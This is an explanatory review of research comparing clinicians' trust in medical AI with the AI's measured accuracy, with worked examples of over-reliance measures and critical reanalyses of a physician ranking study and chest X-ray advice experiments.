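# Comparing clinicians' trust in medical AI with the AI's measured accuracy in studies of over-reliance

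## What is compared when trust is set against accuracy

Clinicians use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, classify skin lesions, suggest diagnoses and answer questions about treatment. These systems make mistakes, and clinicians usually cannot tell right away whether an answer they have to act on is wrong. Studies of over-reliance examine whether clinicians trust an AI system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

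A study comparing trust with accuracy starts with a set of cases, often vignettes, which are short written cases used in place of real patients. For each case, the researchers have a reference answer that they treat as correct, which may come from an exam key, a biopsy or a panel of experts. They score every AI answer against it to get an accuracy baseline, a record of which AI answers were right and which were wrong. They compare this record with the clinician's trust rating or reliance. To give a trust rating, the clinician states how much they trust an answer or a system, on a scale or by ranking. Reliance is whether the clinician accepts the advice, rejects it, or changes a decision because of it.

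### Why neither measure is enough alone

An accuracy score describes only the AI. If a system answers 80% of exam questions correctly, the score doesn't show whether a doctor would catch the errors in the other 20% or act on them. For this reason, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that accuracy is an inadequate endpoint. They study dermatologists who consult a large language model, and point out that average accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become harder to catch. They cite a 2025 systematic review in JAMA, which found that over 95% of 519 studies of language models in healthcare used accuracy as the primary measure.

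The reviewers behind that figure searched two databases for studies published between January 2022 and February 2024 and sorted them under seven headings by what they evaluated. A study could fall under more than one heading. Accuracy was the primary one in 95.4% of studies. Fairness, bias and toxicity appeared in 15.8%, and "calibration and uncertainty", meaning the model's own confidence, in 1.2%. No heading covered what clinicians did with the answers, and only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care. Because the search ended in early 2024, the figures describe the first wave of this research, not its present state. Accuracy is a necessary baseline, but measuring it alone leaves out how clinicians use the answers.

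A trust rating doesn't show whether the trust is justified. Doctors who give a system 4.5 out of 5 may be right to do so or badly mistaken.

It is also not obvious what such a rating measures. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent can be a person or a machine. Vignette studies may not meet the vulnerability condition, because nobody is harmed when a clinician misjudges a vignette. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential model from organisational research in which trust without risk is only confidence. On that view, some of the trust ratings in the medical literature are confidence ratings.

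Lee and See place trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and workload, lack of time and the person's confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but not have the time to switch it on. A person can also rely on advice without trusting its source. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

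People's reports of how much they rely on AI can be fairly loosely related to what they do. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with their tendency to follow its recommendations (r = 0.425), so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (r²). Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for observing behaviour, at least outside medicine, and there is no evident reason to expect clinicians to be different.

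Wong and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a split between fields. Computer scientists mostly study actual trustworthiness by looking at the model's performance, while human factors researchers study perceived trustworthiness by looking at the user. The two groups rarely report on the same task. Wong and colleagues want both quantities considered together, and they plot them on one graph, with actual trustworthiness on the horizontal axis, perceived trustworthiness on the vertical axis, and a diagonal where the two match. Over-trust lies above the diagonal and under-trust below it.

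### The four possible outcomes

Appropriate reliance, in its simplest sense, means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose an AI system labels 100 skin lesions as benign or malignant, and biopsies show that 80 of the labels are right. A clinician sees every label and accepts 72 of the 80 right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Clinician accepts or trusts the answer | Clinician rejects or distrusts the answer | Total |
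|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | Appropriate acceptance: 72 | Under-reliance: 8 | 80 |
| AI wrong | Over-reliance: 12 | Appropriate rejection: 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Over-reliance is accepting or trusting AI advice that is wrong. Under-reliance, which some studies call AI aversion, is rejecting or distrusting advice that is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a possible cause of over-reliance. It could explain why a clinician accepted twelve errors, but the clinician might equally have checked each label carefully and found the wrong ones convincing.

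The same table works for trust ratings once the researchers choose a cut-off, such as counting 4 or 5 out of 5 as trust, but the counts then depend partly on that cut-off. They also depend on the reference answers. Suppose these came from a panel of experts rather than a biopsy, and the panel was mistaken about five of the 12 "wrong" labels that the clinician accepted. Those five labels would be correct, so the clinician would have accepted 7 of 15 wrong labels (47%), not 12 of 20 (60%).

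### Calibration and discrimination

The clinician in the example accepts 84% of the labels, and the AI is right 80% of the time, so by that comparison their trust seems about right, or perhaps slightly too high. But they accept 60% of the wrong labels, and 12 of the 84 labels they accept, or one in seven, are wrong.

How can both be true? The acceptance rate is a weighted sum:

acceptance rate = accuracy × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

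With the numbers above, the clinician accepts 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.84 of the labels, or 84 out of 100. Many other pairs of shares give the same total. A clinician who accepted all 80 right labels and only 4 wrong ones would also accept 84, as would one who accepted 64 right labels and all 20 wrong ones. Acceptance close to accuracy therefore shows only that the number of wrong labels accepted is close to the number of right labels rejected. In the first case those numbers are 12 and 8, and their difference of 4 is the gap between 84 and 80.

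Calibration is agreement between the level of trust and the system's accuracy. Discrimination is the ability to trust right answers more than wrong ones, case by case. In the example, calibration is good, so far as the acceptance rate can stand in for trust. Discrimination is modest, because the clinician accepts 90% of right labels and 60% of wrong ones, a difference of 30 percentage points. The difference is 80 points for the clinician who accepts only 4 wrong labels, and minus 20 points, worse than chance, for the one who accepts all 20 wrong labels.

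Despite those 30 points, the clinician makes no more correct decisions than a colleague who accepts every label without looking at the lesion. Both make 80. The clinician's 80 come from accepting 72 right labels and overruling 8 wrong ones.

Matching acceptance to accuracy should not be a goal in itself, because it can lead to fewer correct decisions. Schemmer and colleagues separate random errors, which follow no pattern a person could notice, from systematic ones. If every error is random, they argue, people should always follow the AI when it outperforms them on average and never follow it when it does worse. Suppose a better-performing AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no labels right, with random errors. A clinician who accepted 80 labels at random and reversed the other 20 could expect 64 correct decisions from the accepted labels and 4 from the reversed ones, or 68 in all, compared with 80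 from accepting every label. Accepting every label would therefore be best even for a clinician whose trust was perfectly calibrated, meaning they believed the AI was right four times in five. People can do better by judging case by case only when some errors are systematic, because discrimination requires a pattern they can notice.

In studies that try to improve reliance, greater acceptance of AI advice can look like better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. A general increase in acceptance can produce such a gain if enough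 of the advice is right.

In the invented example, the 60% describes how the clinician handles wrong labels, while the one in seven also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the clinician kept the same habits with an AI that was right 95 times in 100, about one accepted label in thirty would be wrong. With an AI that was right half the time, two in five would be wrong.

### What an unaided first answer adds

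The two-by-two table does not show what the clinician would have decided without the AI. Some of the 12 wrong labels the clinician accepted may have matched what they already thought, so the AI would have confirmed those errors rather than caused them.

Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by borrowing a design from research on advice between people. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The design has become usual: 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* include a version of it. With each of the three steps either right or wrong, there are eight possible patterns. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the AI agrees with the first answer, because nobody can then tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The remaining four give two measures, relative AI reliance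 (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = (cases first wrong, AI right, final answer right) ÷ (cases first wrong, AI right)

RSR = (cases first right, AI wrong, final answer right) ÷ (cases first right, AI wrong)

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Someone who follows every piece of advice scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who ignores all of it scores the reverse. Over-reliance has a narrower meaning in this framework than in the table above, since it covers only cases where the person started with the right answer and gave it up.

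The difference can be large. Suppose the clinician in the example had first judged all 100 lesions alone and got 70 right, of which the AI labelled 60 correctly and 10 incorrectly. Of the 72 correct labels the clinician accepted, 60 matched their first judgement and 12 changed it. The AI could have corrected them on 20 lesions, so RAIR is 12/20, or 60%, well below the 90% in the simple count. Of the 12 wrong labels they accepted, 10 matched errors they had already made and 2 replaced a correct judgement. They kept their correct judgement on the other 8 of the 10 lesions that only the AI got wrong, so RSR is 80%, which makes them look much better than the simple count, in which they accepted 60% of wrong labels.

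Now suppose the clinician had correctly labelled all 20 of the lesions the AI mislabelled before seeing its advice. The two-by-two table would not change, but in all 12 cases where the clinician accepted a wrong label, they would have abandoned a correct answer, so RSR would fall to 40%. After seeing the advice, the clinician would correct 12 errors and introduce 12, so total accuracy would stay at 80%.

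Schemmer and colleagues also propose a stricter test, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The clinician who scored 70 alone fails this test because their score of 80 with advice only equals the AI's.

These measures can depend on very few cases. RSR in the first version uses only 10 of the 100 cases, so one more change of mind would move it by 10 points. Researchers can get more such cases by choosing items the AI gets wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues did when they tested their measures on 200 people who sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Their AI was 86% accurate, but they picked the 16 reviews each person saw so that half of the advice was wrong. RAIR and RSR still work with such a selection, because each is calculated from only right or only wrong advice. Calibration is harder to judge,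 because it is unclear whether a participant's trust should match 86% or 50%.

Some advice is a number, such as the probability of a disease, and people can move part of the way towards it. Researchers then commonly use the weight of advice, which *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) gives as:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A clinician who first puts the chance of a blood clot at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the case is excluded. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so researchers can't tell whether a weight of 0.25 is good or bad until they split the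 cases by whether the advice was right.

RAIR, RSR and weight of advice all require clinicians to answer first without the AI, while trust ratings and the two-by-two table do not. A study that showed clinicians the AI's output from the start can report how many of its wrong answers they accepted, but not how many correct answers of their own they abandoned because of it.

### Across systems, across cases and across clinicians

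"Does trust follow accuracy?" is three questions, and an answer to one of them need not hold for the others.

Comparisons across systems test whether clinicians trust more accurate systems more. Lee and See call this resolution, which is poor when a large range of capability corresponds to a small range of trust. Clinicians' trust can have good resolution even if they cannot recognise a wrong answer. For example, they might rank three systems correctly by accuracy because they know the systems' reputations, but rate each system's right and wrong answers alike.

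Comparing trust with accuracy across a single system's cases shows whether clinicians trust it more when it is right. This is called discrimination, and it matters most directly to the patient being treated. Discrimination also affects comparisons between systems. If clinicians know nothing about the systems and judge only the answers, acceptance rises with accuracy at a rate equal to the share of correct answers they accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. For the clinician in the example, that difference is 0.30, so acceptance would be only 3 points higher for an AI that was 10 points more accurate. If clinicians trust a good system barely more than a mediocre one, the reason may be weak discrimination between answers rather than indifference to quality.

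Comparing clinicians with one another shows whether those who trust the AI more have better reason to. When everyone in a study uses the same system on the same cases, the AI's accuracy is the same for all of them, so it cannot explain differences in their trust. Clinicians differ, however, in how well they tell right advice from wrong and in how accurate they are without the AI. A dermatologist who is right 95% of the time alone has less reason to defer to an AI with 80% accuracy than a trainee who is right 60% of the time alone.

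People who are more trusting of automation can catch more of its errors than people who are less trusting. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people with high general trust may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. Whatever the explanation, a clinician's general trust in AI is weak evidence about which wrong answers they will accept.

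## Physicians ranking three models' answers to 315 cases

Yan and colleagues (June 2026) asked whether physicians trust an AI model more when they can watch it use tools. While it reasons, a tool-using or "agentic" model can search the medical literature, point to the part of an image it is interpreting or run a clinical calculator, and the user sees these steps. Three physicians compared one such model with two others on 315 cases. The researchers then checked which answers were right and compared the results with the physicians' judgements.

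They report that physicians trusted 23.9% of the tool-using model's wrong answers and distrusted 52.9% of the right answers the same model gave without tools. The first figure looks like over-reliance and the second like a strong aversion to good advice. But the physicians had to express their trust by ranking the three answers against one another, and both figures depend on that method.

### The cases and the models

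The cases came from a pool of 4,460 multiple-choice exam questions that Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe in *MedXpertQA*. They collected 37,543 questions, mostly from American licensing and specialty exams, and kept those that both people and AI models found hard. They reworded the remaining questions so that models were less likely to have been trained on them, and had licensed physicians review them. The pool includes 2,005 questions with images.

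Yan and colleagues used 315 cases that combined a written history with medical images. The models had to write their answers without a list of options. The three models were OpenAI's o3 with its tools, o3 without them, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers. Zuo and colleagues had used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, among other models, to filter out easy questions, so the pool over-represents questions that GPT-4o gets wrong.

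These cases are hard even with answer options. Zuo and colleagues report that people preparing for licensing exams chose the right option in 45.5% of the image questions, GPT-4o in 42.8%, and o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, in 56.3% of a sample. When no options were given, o3 was right in 34.9% of the 315 cases with tools and 22.2% without tools, so most of the answers the physicians judged were wrong.

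All three models date from 2025 or earlier. Yan and colleagues chose o3 because the interfaces of newer models hide which tools they call and what those tools return. Later models do much better on this material. Mercor, a company that sells AI evaluations, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 79.5%, Opus 5 at 79.8% and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 83.5% on the original image questions in multiple-choice form. On 200 questions in Mercor's own extended version, the three score between 62.7% and 64.7%. The accuracy in the physicians' study is therefore out of date, and so is any figure that depends on it, such as the share of trusted answers that were wrong. An older model can still help show how physicians react to visible tool use.

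### Two judgements on each case

The physicians first compared the models' reasoning traces, the written records of how each model reached its answer. They preferred the tool-using model's trace in 265 of 315 cases (84.1%), and in 89.6% of the treatment-planning cases. Yan and colleagues call this cognitive trust.

To find out why physicians preferred the tool-using trace in 265 cases, the researchers reviewed the physicians' notes and the logs of tool use. The main reason was citations of literature or guidelines in 119 cases, the model's pointing to the relevant part of an image in 69, its correction of its own earlier reasoning in 66, and its use of a clinical calculator in 11. In the 50 cases where physicians rejected the tool-using trace, the most common complaint was that it kept returning to the same points (21 cases). In another 15, the model had found relevant evidence but misapplied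 it.

The physicians then ranked the three final answers from 1 to 3 by how willing they would be to rely on them. They put o3 with tools first in 154 cases and o3 without tools first in 100, which leaves 61 for GPT-4o. For treatment plans, o3 with tools had a moderate advantage over GPT-4o (a rank-biserial correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no preference and 1 means every difference in rank favours o3 with tools). Its advantage over o3 without tools was smaller, at 0.23.

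The physicians' preferences for reasoning traces and their rankings of answers were correlated (Spearman 0.608) but often differed. They ranked the tool-using model's answer first in 153 of the 265 cases where they preferred its trace, and in 1 of the 50 where they rejected the trace. In the other 112 cases where they preferred its trace, they ranked another model's answer higher.

A physician's preference for a trace is also weak evidence that its conclusion is right. o3 with tools gave only 110 right answers, so at least 155 of the 265 preferred traces ended in a wrong one. A physician can reasonably prefer the better of two bad arguments, so these preferences don't necessarily show misplaced trust.

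Physicians may also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. For *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 votes from clinicians who had put their own questions to pairs of anonymous models. Clinicians gave written reasons for 153 of the votes, citing depth and detail in about a third of them and accuracy in about a fifth. Answers with more bold text also tended to win. Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians could favor wrong answers too often when they are persuasive. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) likewise notes that the rankings on Compar:IA, a French government-backed site where the public votes between models, measure preference rather than factual accuracy. In the study of 315 cases, the visible searches and calculations may have improved the answers, made them look more careful, or both.

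### How the answers were marked

To measure the models' accuracy, Yan and colleagues had another AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compare each answer with the exam key. An answer could include up to five suggestions and counted as right if any of them matched.

This lenient rule complicates the comparison with trust. Suppose the correct diagnosis is sarcoidosis, and a model lists tuberculosis first and sarcoidosis fourth. The judge marks the answer right. A physician who ranks that answer last because tuberculosis is a poor leading diagnosis then counts as distrusting a right answer, while a physician who ranks it first and would treat the patient for tuberculosis counts as trusting appropriately.

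Counting only the first suggestion would have lowered the number of right answers or left it the same. Yan and colleagues name the AI judge as a possible source of bias, and exam answer keys also contain errors.

### Rebuilding the tables

To compare the rankings with this baseline, Yan and colleagues reduced three ranks to two categories. First place meant trust, and second or third place meant no trust. They did this for the two versions of o3. The published error counts, percentages and totals are enough to recover all the cells:

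| | Ranked first ("trust") | Ranked second or third ("no trust") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools, right | 105 | 5 | 110 |
| o3 with tools, wrong | 49 | 156 | 205 |
| o3 without tools, right | 33 | 37 | 70 |
| o3 without tools, wrong | 67 | 178 | 245 |

The physicians trusted 49 of 205 wrong answers with tools (23.9%, the published over-reliance rate) and 67 of 245 without tools (27.3%). They distrusted 5 of 110 right answers with tools (4.5%) and 37 of 70 without (52.9%). Yan and colleagues report the 27.3% as 27.4% and the 4.5% as 4.6%, a rounding difference.

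The chance that a trusted answer was wrong was higher than the over-reliance rate. Of the 154 answers from the tool-using version that physicians put first, 49 (31.8%) were wrong, compared with 67 of 100 for o3 without tools. The two versions had similar over-reliance rates, 24% and 27%, but a first-ranked answer from the version without tools was about twice as likely to be wrong, because that version was wrong more often overall and physicians put fewer than half of its right answers first.

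The over-reliance rate also depends heavily on which ranks count as trust. The physicians ranked 101 of the tool-using answers second. They might rank an answer second because it was good but slightly worse than the first, or because it was wrong but less dangerous than the third. Counting second place as trust would bring the number of trusted tool-using answers to 255. Between 105 and 110 of these were right, so between 145 and 150 were wrong. The same rankings would then give an over-reliance rate of 71% to 73% instead of 23.9%.

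### What a forced ranking does to the counts

If all three models are right in every case, a physician can still put only one of them first, so two out of three right answers count as distrusted and the "aversion" rate is 67%. If all three are always wrong, the physician still has to put one first, so the "over-reliance" rate is 33%. Both rates would be the same no matter how well the physician ranked the answers.

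First-place rankings cannot measure whether physicians' trust matches the models' accuracy. Physicians must rank one answer first in each case even if they trust none of them, so the three models' average share of first places is always one third, whether the models are right 95% of the time or 5%.

How much of the published result could come from the ranking alone? A physician who never put a wrong answer first when a right one was available could have produced every count in the table above. Here is one invented breakdown of the 315 cases that does so:

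| Which o3 answers were right | Cases | o3 with tools first | o3 without tools first | GPT-4o first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 37 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Only with tools | 73 | 68 | 0 | 5 |
| Only without tools | 33 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Neither | 172 | 49 | 67 | 56 |
| Total | 315 | 154 | 100 | 61 |

If GPT-4o was right in the five cases in the second row where it ranked first, and wrong in the 116 cases in the fourth row where an o3 answer ranked first, then this physician made no mistakes. In 37 cases, both versions of o3 were right and the physician preferred the one that showed its sources and calculations. The right answer from o3 without tools therefore ranked second or third in 37 of 70 cases, which is the published 52.9%. In the 116 cases, all three answers were wrong, and the physician had to rank one of them first.

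The breakdown is invented, and the real one may differ, but the published counts limit by how much. Physicians ranked a correct o3 answer below first place 42 times, 5 times for the version with tools and 37 for the version without. Whenever both versions were right, at least one of them ranked below first, so both were right in at most 42 cases. If their correct answers had overlapped only by chance, both would have been right in about 24 cases (110 × 70 ÷ 315). The real number is likely higher, because two versions of the same model probably get many of the same questions right.

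Even if only 24 cases were answered correctly both with and without tools, they would account for much of the aversion figure. Physicians ranked o3 with tools below first place in only five of the cases it got right, so they must have ranked it first in at least 19 of the 24. In those 19 cases, the correct answer without tools could not also be first. At least half of the 37 apparent aversions would therefore result from the ranking, and all 37 would if there were 42 such cases.

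A similar limit applies to over-reliance. Physicians ranked a wrong o3 answer first 116 times, 49 times from o3 with tools and 67 from o3 without them. They passed over a right o3 answer only 42 times, so in at least 74 of those 116 instances the other version of o3 was wrong too. In those instances, physicians could have chosen a right answer only if GPT-4o had given one.

Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by letting clinicians vote for either answer, a tie or neither. Clinicians sometimes want to choose neither. Two of the five comments on accuracy that the paper prints as examples begin by saying that both models are wrong. In a forced ranking, these clinicians would have had to put one of those answers first and would have been counted as over-reliant.

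### The physicians could often tell right from wrong

The same counts reflect better on the physicians. The two versions of o3 gave 180 right answers in total, and physicians ranked a right one first in 138 cases. If the two versions were never right on the same case, there were 180 cases with exactly one right o3 answer, and physicians ranked it first in 77% of them. Any overlap would raise that share. If both versions were right on 24 cases, only one was right on 132, and physicians ranked the right answer first in at least 114 of those, or 86%.

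Ranking the three answers at random would put the right one first a third of the time. A general preference for tool use does not explain the result either, because physicians put the tool-using model's answer first in 95% of the cases where it was right and 24% of those where it was wrong. This gap shows that they distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but it is hard to interpret as a level of trust because they were ranking the answers against each other.

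The result is surprisingly good for questions that exam candidates get right less than half the time. Practising physicians know more than candidates, and recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. The five-suggestion rule could also have helped. An answer that covers more possibilities is more likely to match the answer key, and physicians may rank it higher for thoroughness without knowing which possibility is correct.

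To separate these explanations, one would reanalyze the individual cases, keeping only those with at least one right and one wrong answer. In those cases, ranking a wrong answer first is an error because a right one was available. The cases in which all three models were wrong could show which wrong answer physicians found most appealing, but not whether they would have relied on any of them.

### The chi-square test

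Yan and colleagues conclude that the tool-using model reduced errors of trust overall. They count 54 errors with tools (49 of over-reliance and 5 of aversion) and 104 without (67 of over-reliance and 37 of aversion), and report a chi-square of 21.12 with P < 0.001.

That value is what an ordinary chi-square test gives for 54 errors in one group of 315 cases and 104 in a separate group of 315:

χ² = 630 × (54 × 211 − 261 × 104)² ÷ (315 × 315 × 158 × 472) = 21.12

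There were no separate groups. Both versions answered the same 315 cases, and the physicians ranked them side by side, so a first place for one ruled out a first place for the other. The ordinary test assumes independent observations. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, recommends McNemar's test for two classifiers on the same data. It uses only the cases in which the two differ. In the form given in *Biostatistics*, it is:

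χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of cases with an error of trust only for o3 without tools, and c is the number with an error only for o3 with tools. Their difference is always 104 − 54 = 50, but their sum depends on how many cases had an error for both versions. Both versions can have an error only when at least one right answer was ranked below first place, so there were at most 42 such cases. The sum b + c is therefore between 74 and 158, which gives a chi-square between 15.8 and 33.8 and P below 0.001 across that range.

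So the choice of test was wrong, but the difference is still statistically significant with the right one. The problem is what the test counts. In the invented breakdown, the physician makes no mistakes, no case has an error for both versions, and McNemar's test gives 15.8. The difference in "errors of trust" can therefore be highly significant even when the physician has made none.

There is also the matter of how few people did the ranking. McNemar's test treats the 315 pairs as independent, but three physicians produced all of them, and each will have had their own habits. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* deals with a similar problem, because each patient and relative in that study answered many questions. Ignoring the grouping can make a result look more certain than it is. The study uses an adjusted test that first works out a difference d for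 each group of answers. With three physicians as the groups, the formula becomes:

χ² = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)² ÷ (d₁² + d₂² + d₃²)

The adjusted test statistic is at most 3, which it reaches when all three physicians show the same difference. Significance at the usual 5% level requires 3.84, so no result from three physicians could be significant. The test is meant for many more groups, and a non-significant result here would not show that there is no difference. But having many cases cannot make up for having few physicians when the question is how physicians in general behave. All three practised in the United States, and Yan and colleagues call for broader panels and note that personal bias may affect the rankings.

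### An intention, with no decision behind it

Yan and colleagues call the ranking "behavioral reliance", but in Lee and See's chain from beliefs to behaviour it is at most an intention. The physicians stated which answer they would be most willing to rely on. They treated no patients and made no diagnosis that the advice could change. A physician might rank an answer first and still order another test before acting on it.

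The ranking is therefore a relative trust rating. RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated for these physicians because they made no decision before or after seeing the advice.

The evidence that the physicians preferred visible tool use is stronger, because they were asked to compare models. The three physicians preferred the tool-using model's reasoning in five out of six cases and ranked its answer first more often than either alternative. The study doesn't show whether they would have acted on that answer. Testing that would require asking about each answer separately and letting physicians reject all three.

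## Radiologists who rated AI advice lower but relied on it as much

An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), asked doctors about each piece of advice separately and let them reject it. It showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each doctor saw eight cases, each with a short clinical history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. The diagnosis was right in six cases and wrong in two, which were chosen at random.

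Human experts, not an AI, wrote all the advice, including plausible findings to support the wrong diagnoses. The researchers told each doctor either that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, or that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing on a par with experts. Since the advice was the same under both labels, this design isolates the effect of the label. It is less informative about real AI errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than errors that radiologists invent.

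For each case, the doctors answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 7: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. The average of the four answers is the study's rating of advice quality. The doctors also accepted the proposed diagnosis, accepted it with a slight change, or rejected it and wrote their own. The study therefore has both a rating and a decision for every case, while many studies have only the rating. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that 57 of 140 studies measured trust, and 41 of those used self-reports.

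### Right and wrong advice

Wrong advice lowered the ratings by 1.00 point among radiologists and by 0.40 among the other doctors. These drops are a sixth and a fifteenth of the scale's six-point range.

Wrong advice also made the final diagnoses much worse. Accuracy was 40.1 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice among radiologists, and 37.5 points lower among the others. These similar figures hide a large difference in discrimination, which the individual results bring out. Of the radiologists, 38 (27.5%) accepted both wrong diagnoses, 39 rejected both and 61 accepted one. Of the other doctors, 53 (41.7%) accepted both, 22 rejected both and 52 accepted one. Adding the published differences in accuracy gives the share of right advice that each group accepted:

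| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | about 90% | about 75% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 137 of 276 (50%) | 158 of 254 (62%) |
| Difference | about 41 points | about 13 points |

Gaube and colleagues write that doctors with less expertise were particularly inclined to agree with advice, but this holds only for the wrong advice. Over all eight cases, radiologists accepted about 80% of the advice and the less expert doctors about 72%. The less expert doctors were worse at telling when to agree. Their ratings also suggest this, since they marked wrong advice down by less than half as much as radiologists did.

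These figures combine doctors who thought the advice came from an AI with doctors who thought it came from a colleague, so they measure reliance on advice in general.

### What the AI label changed

Radiologists rated advice 0.53 points lower when it carried the AI label (p = 0.001). The difference among the other doctors was 0.22 points, which could be due to chance. The label did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy in either group, and Gaube and colleagues conclude that the radiologists' stated aversion to AI advice did not affect their reliance on it.

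However, equal accuracy does not prove equal reliance. Suppose doctors receive right advice in six cases and wrong advice in two. If they accept 90% of a colleague's right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, they diagnose 80% of cases correctly. If they are warier of an AI and accept 80% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice, they also diagnose 80% correctly, because the errors they add by rejecting more right advice equal the errors they avoid by rejecting more wrong advice.

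A better test, using the same data, is to compare doctors' accuracy when the AI's advice was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if the doctor accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, so doctors who relied less on the AI would show a smaller gap between the two. In the invented example, the gap shrinks from 40 points to zero. In the actual data, it did not differ significantly between the labels (p = 0.394 among radiologists and 0.105 among the others). The conclusion still holds, but if the label affected acceptance of right and wrong advice alike, the published estimates allow a difference of up to about 12 percentage points in how often radiologists accepted wrong advice.

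Wrong advice also reduced accuracy by about as much when it was attributed to Dr. Johnson, so there is no sign in this study that the harm is specific to AI, though results from other trials suggest otherwise.

### Why ratings and decisions might part

Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, that the ratings may not have reflected the radiologists' real attitudes, or that the radiologists gave socially desirable answers.

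The size of the rating difference does not convincingly explain why radiologists relied on AI-labelled advice as much as other advice. When advice was wrong, they rated it one point lower and accepted it 41 percentage points less often. The AI label lowered ratings by half a point. If that drop meant the same as one caused by wrong advice, they should have accepted AI-labelled advice about 20 percentage points less often, and the study was large enough to detect that.

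But a half-point difference may well mean something else when the label causes it. Two of the four questions, on trust and future consultation, are about the source of the advice rather than the case. A radiologist can think poorly of CHEST-AI and still agree that this patient has a collapsed lung. If the label had lowered only those two answers, by about 1.06 points each, the average would still have fallen by 0.53. The four answers tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.89), so such a clean split is unlikely, but a partial one is possible. The data are public, so anyone could check each question separately.

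The ratings probably reflected real attitudes, since they rose with the accuracy of the advice and, among radiologists, correlated with confidence in the diagnosis (r = 0.43). But those attitudes seem to have had little effect on whether a radiologist accepted a particular diagnosis.

Research outside medicine supports this reading. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events with advice from different sources. Participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them. Its influence depended most on how close it was to their own first estimate and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

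Doctors' opinions of AI were an equally poor predictor of how much they relied on it in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. An AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour. Yet when asked how likely they were to use such a system, senior doctors averaged 2.16 out of 5 and those in training 2.55. A doctor's attitude to AI accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how closely they followed its doses, and doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely. Nobody knows the right dose in these cases, so the experiment cannot show whether following the AI was a mistake.

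People may also rely on a source they trust little because it is easy to consult. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reported low trust in AI but relied on it heavily, because they trusted sources that seemed competent but relied on those they felt comfortable approaching. In the X-ray experiment, the advice was already on the screen, so CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson were equally easy to consult.

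### The follow-up with only correct advice

Two years later, the group repeated the experiment with the same materials and labels, but with correct advice in every case. For *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), they recruited 223 doctors and added arrows marking the problem on some of the X-rays. They analysed six of the eight cases because the other two had no arrows to test.

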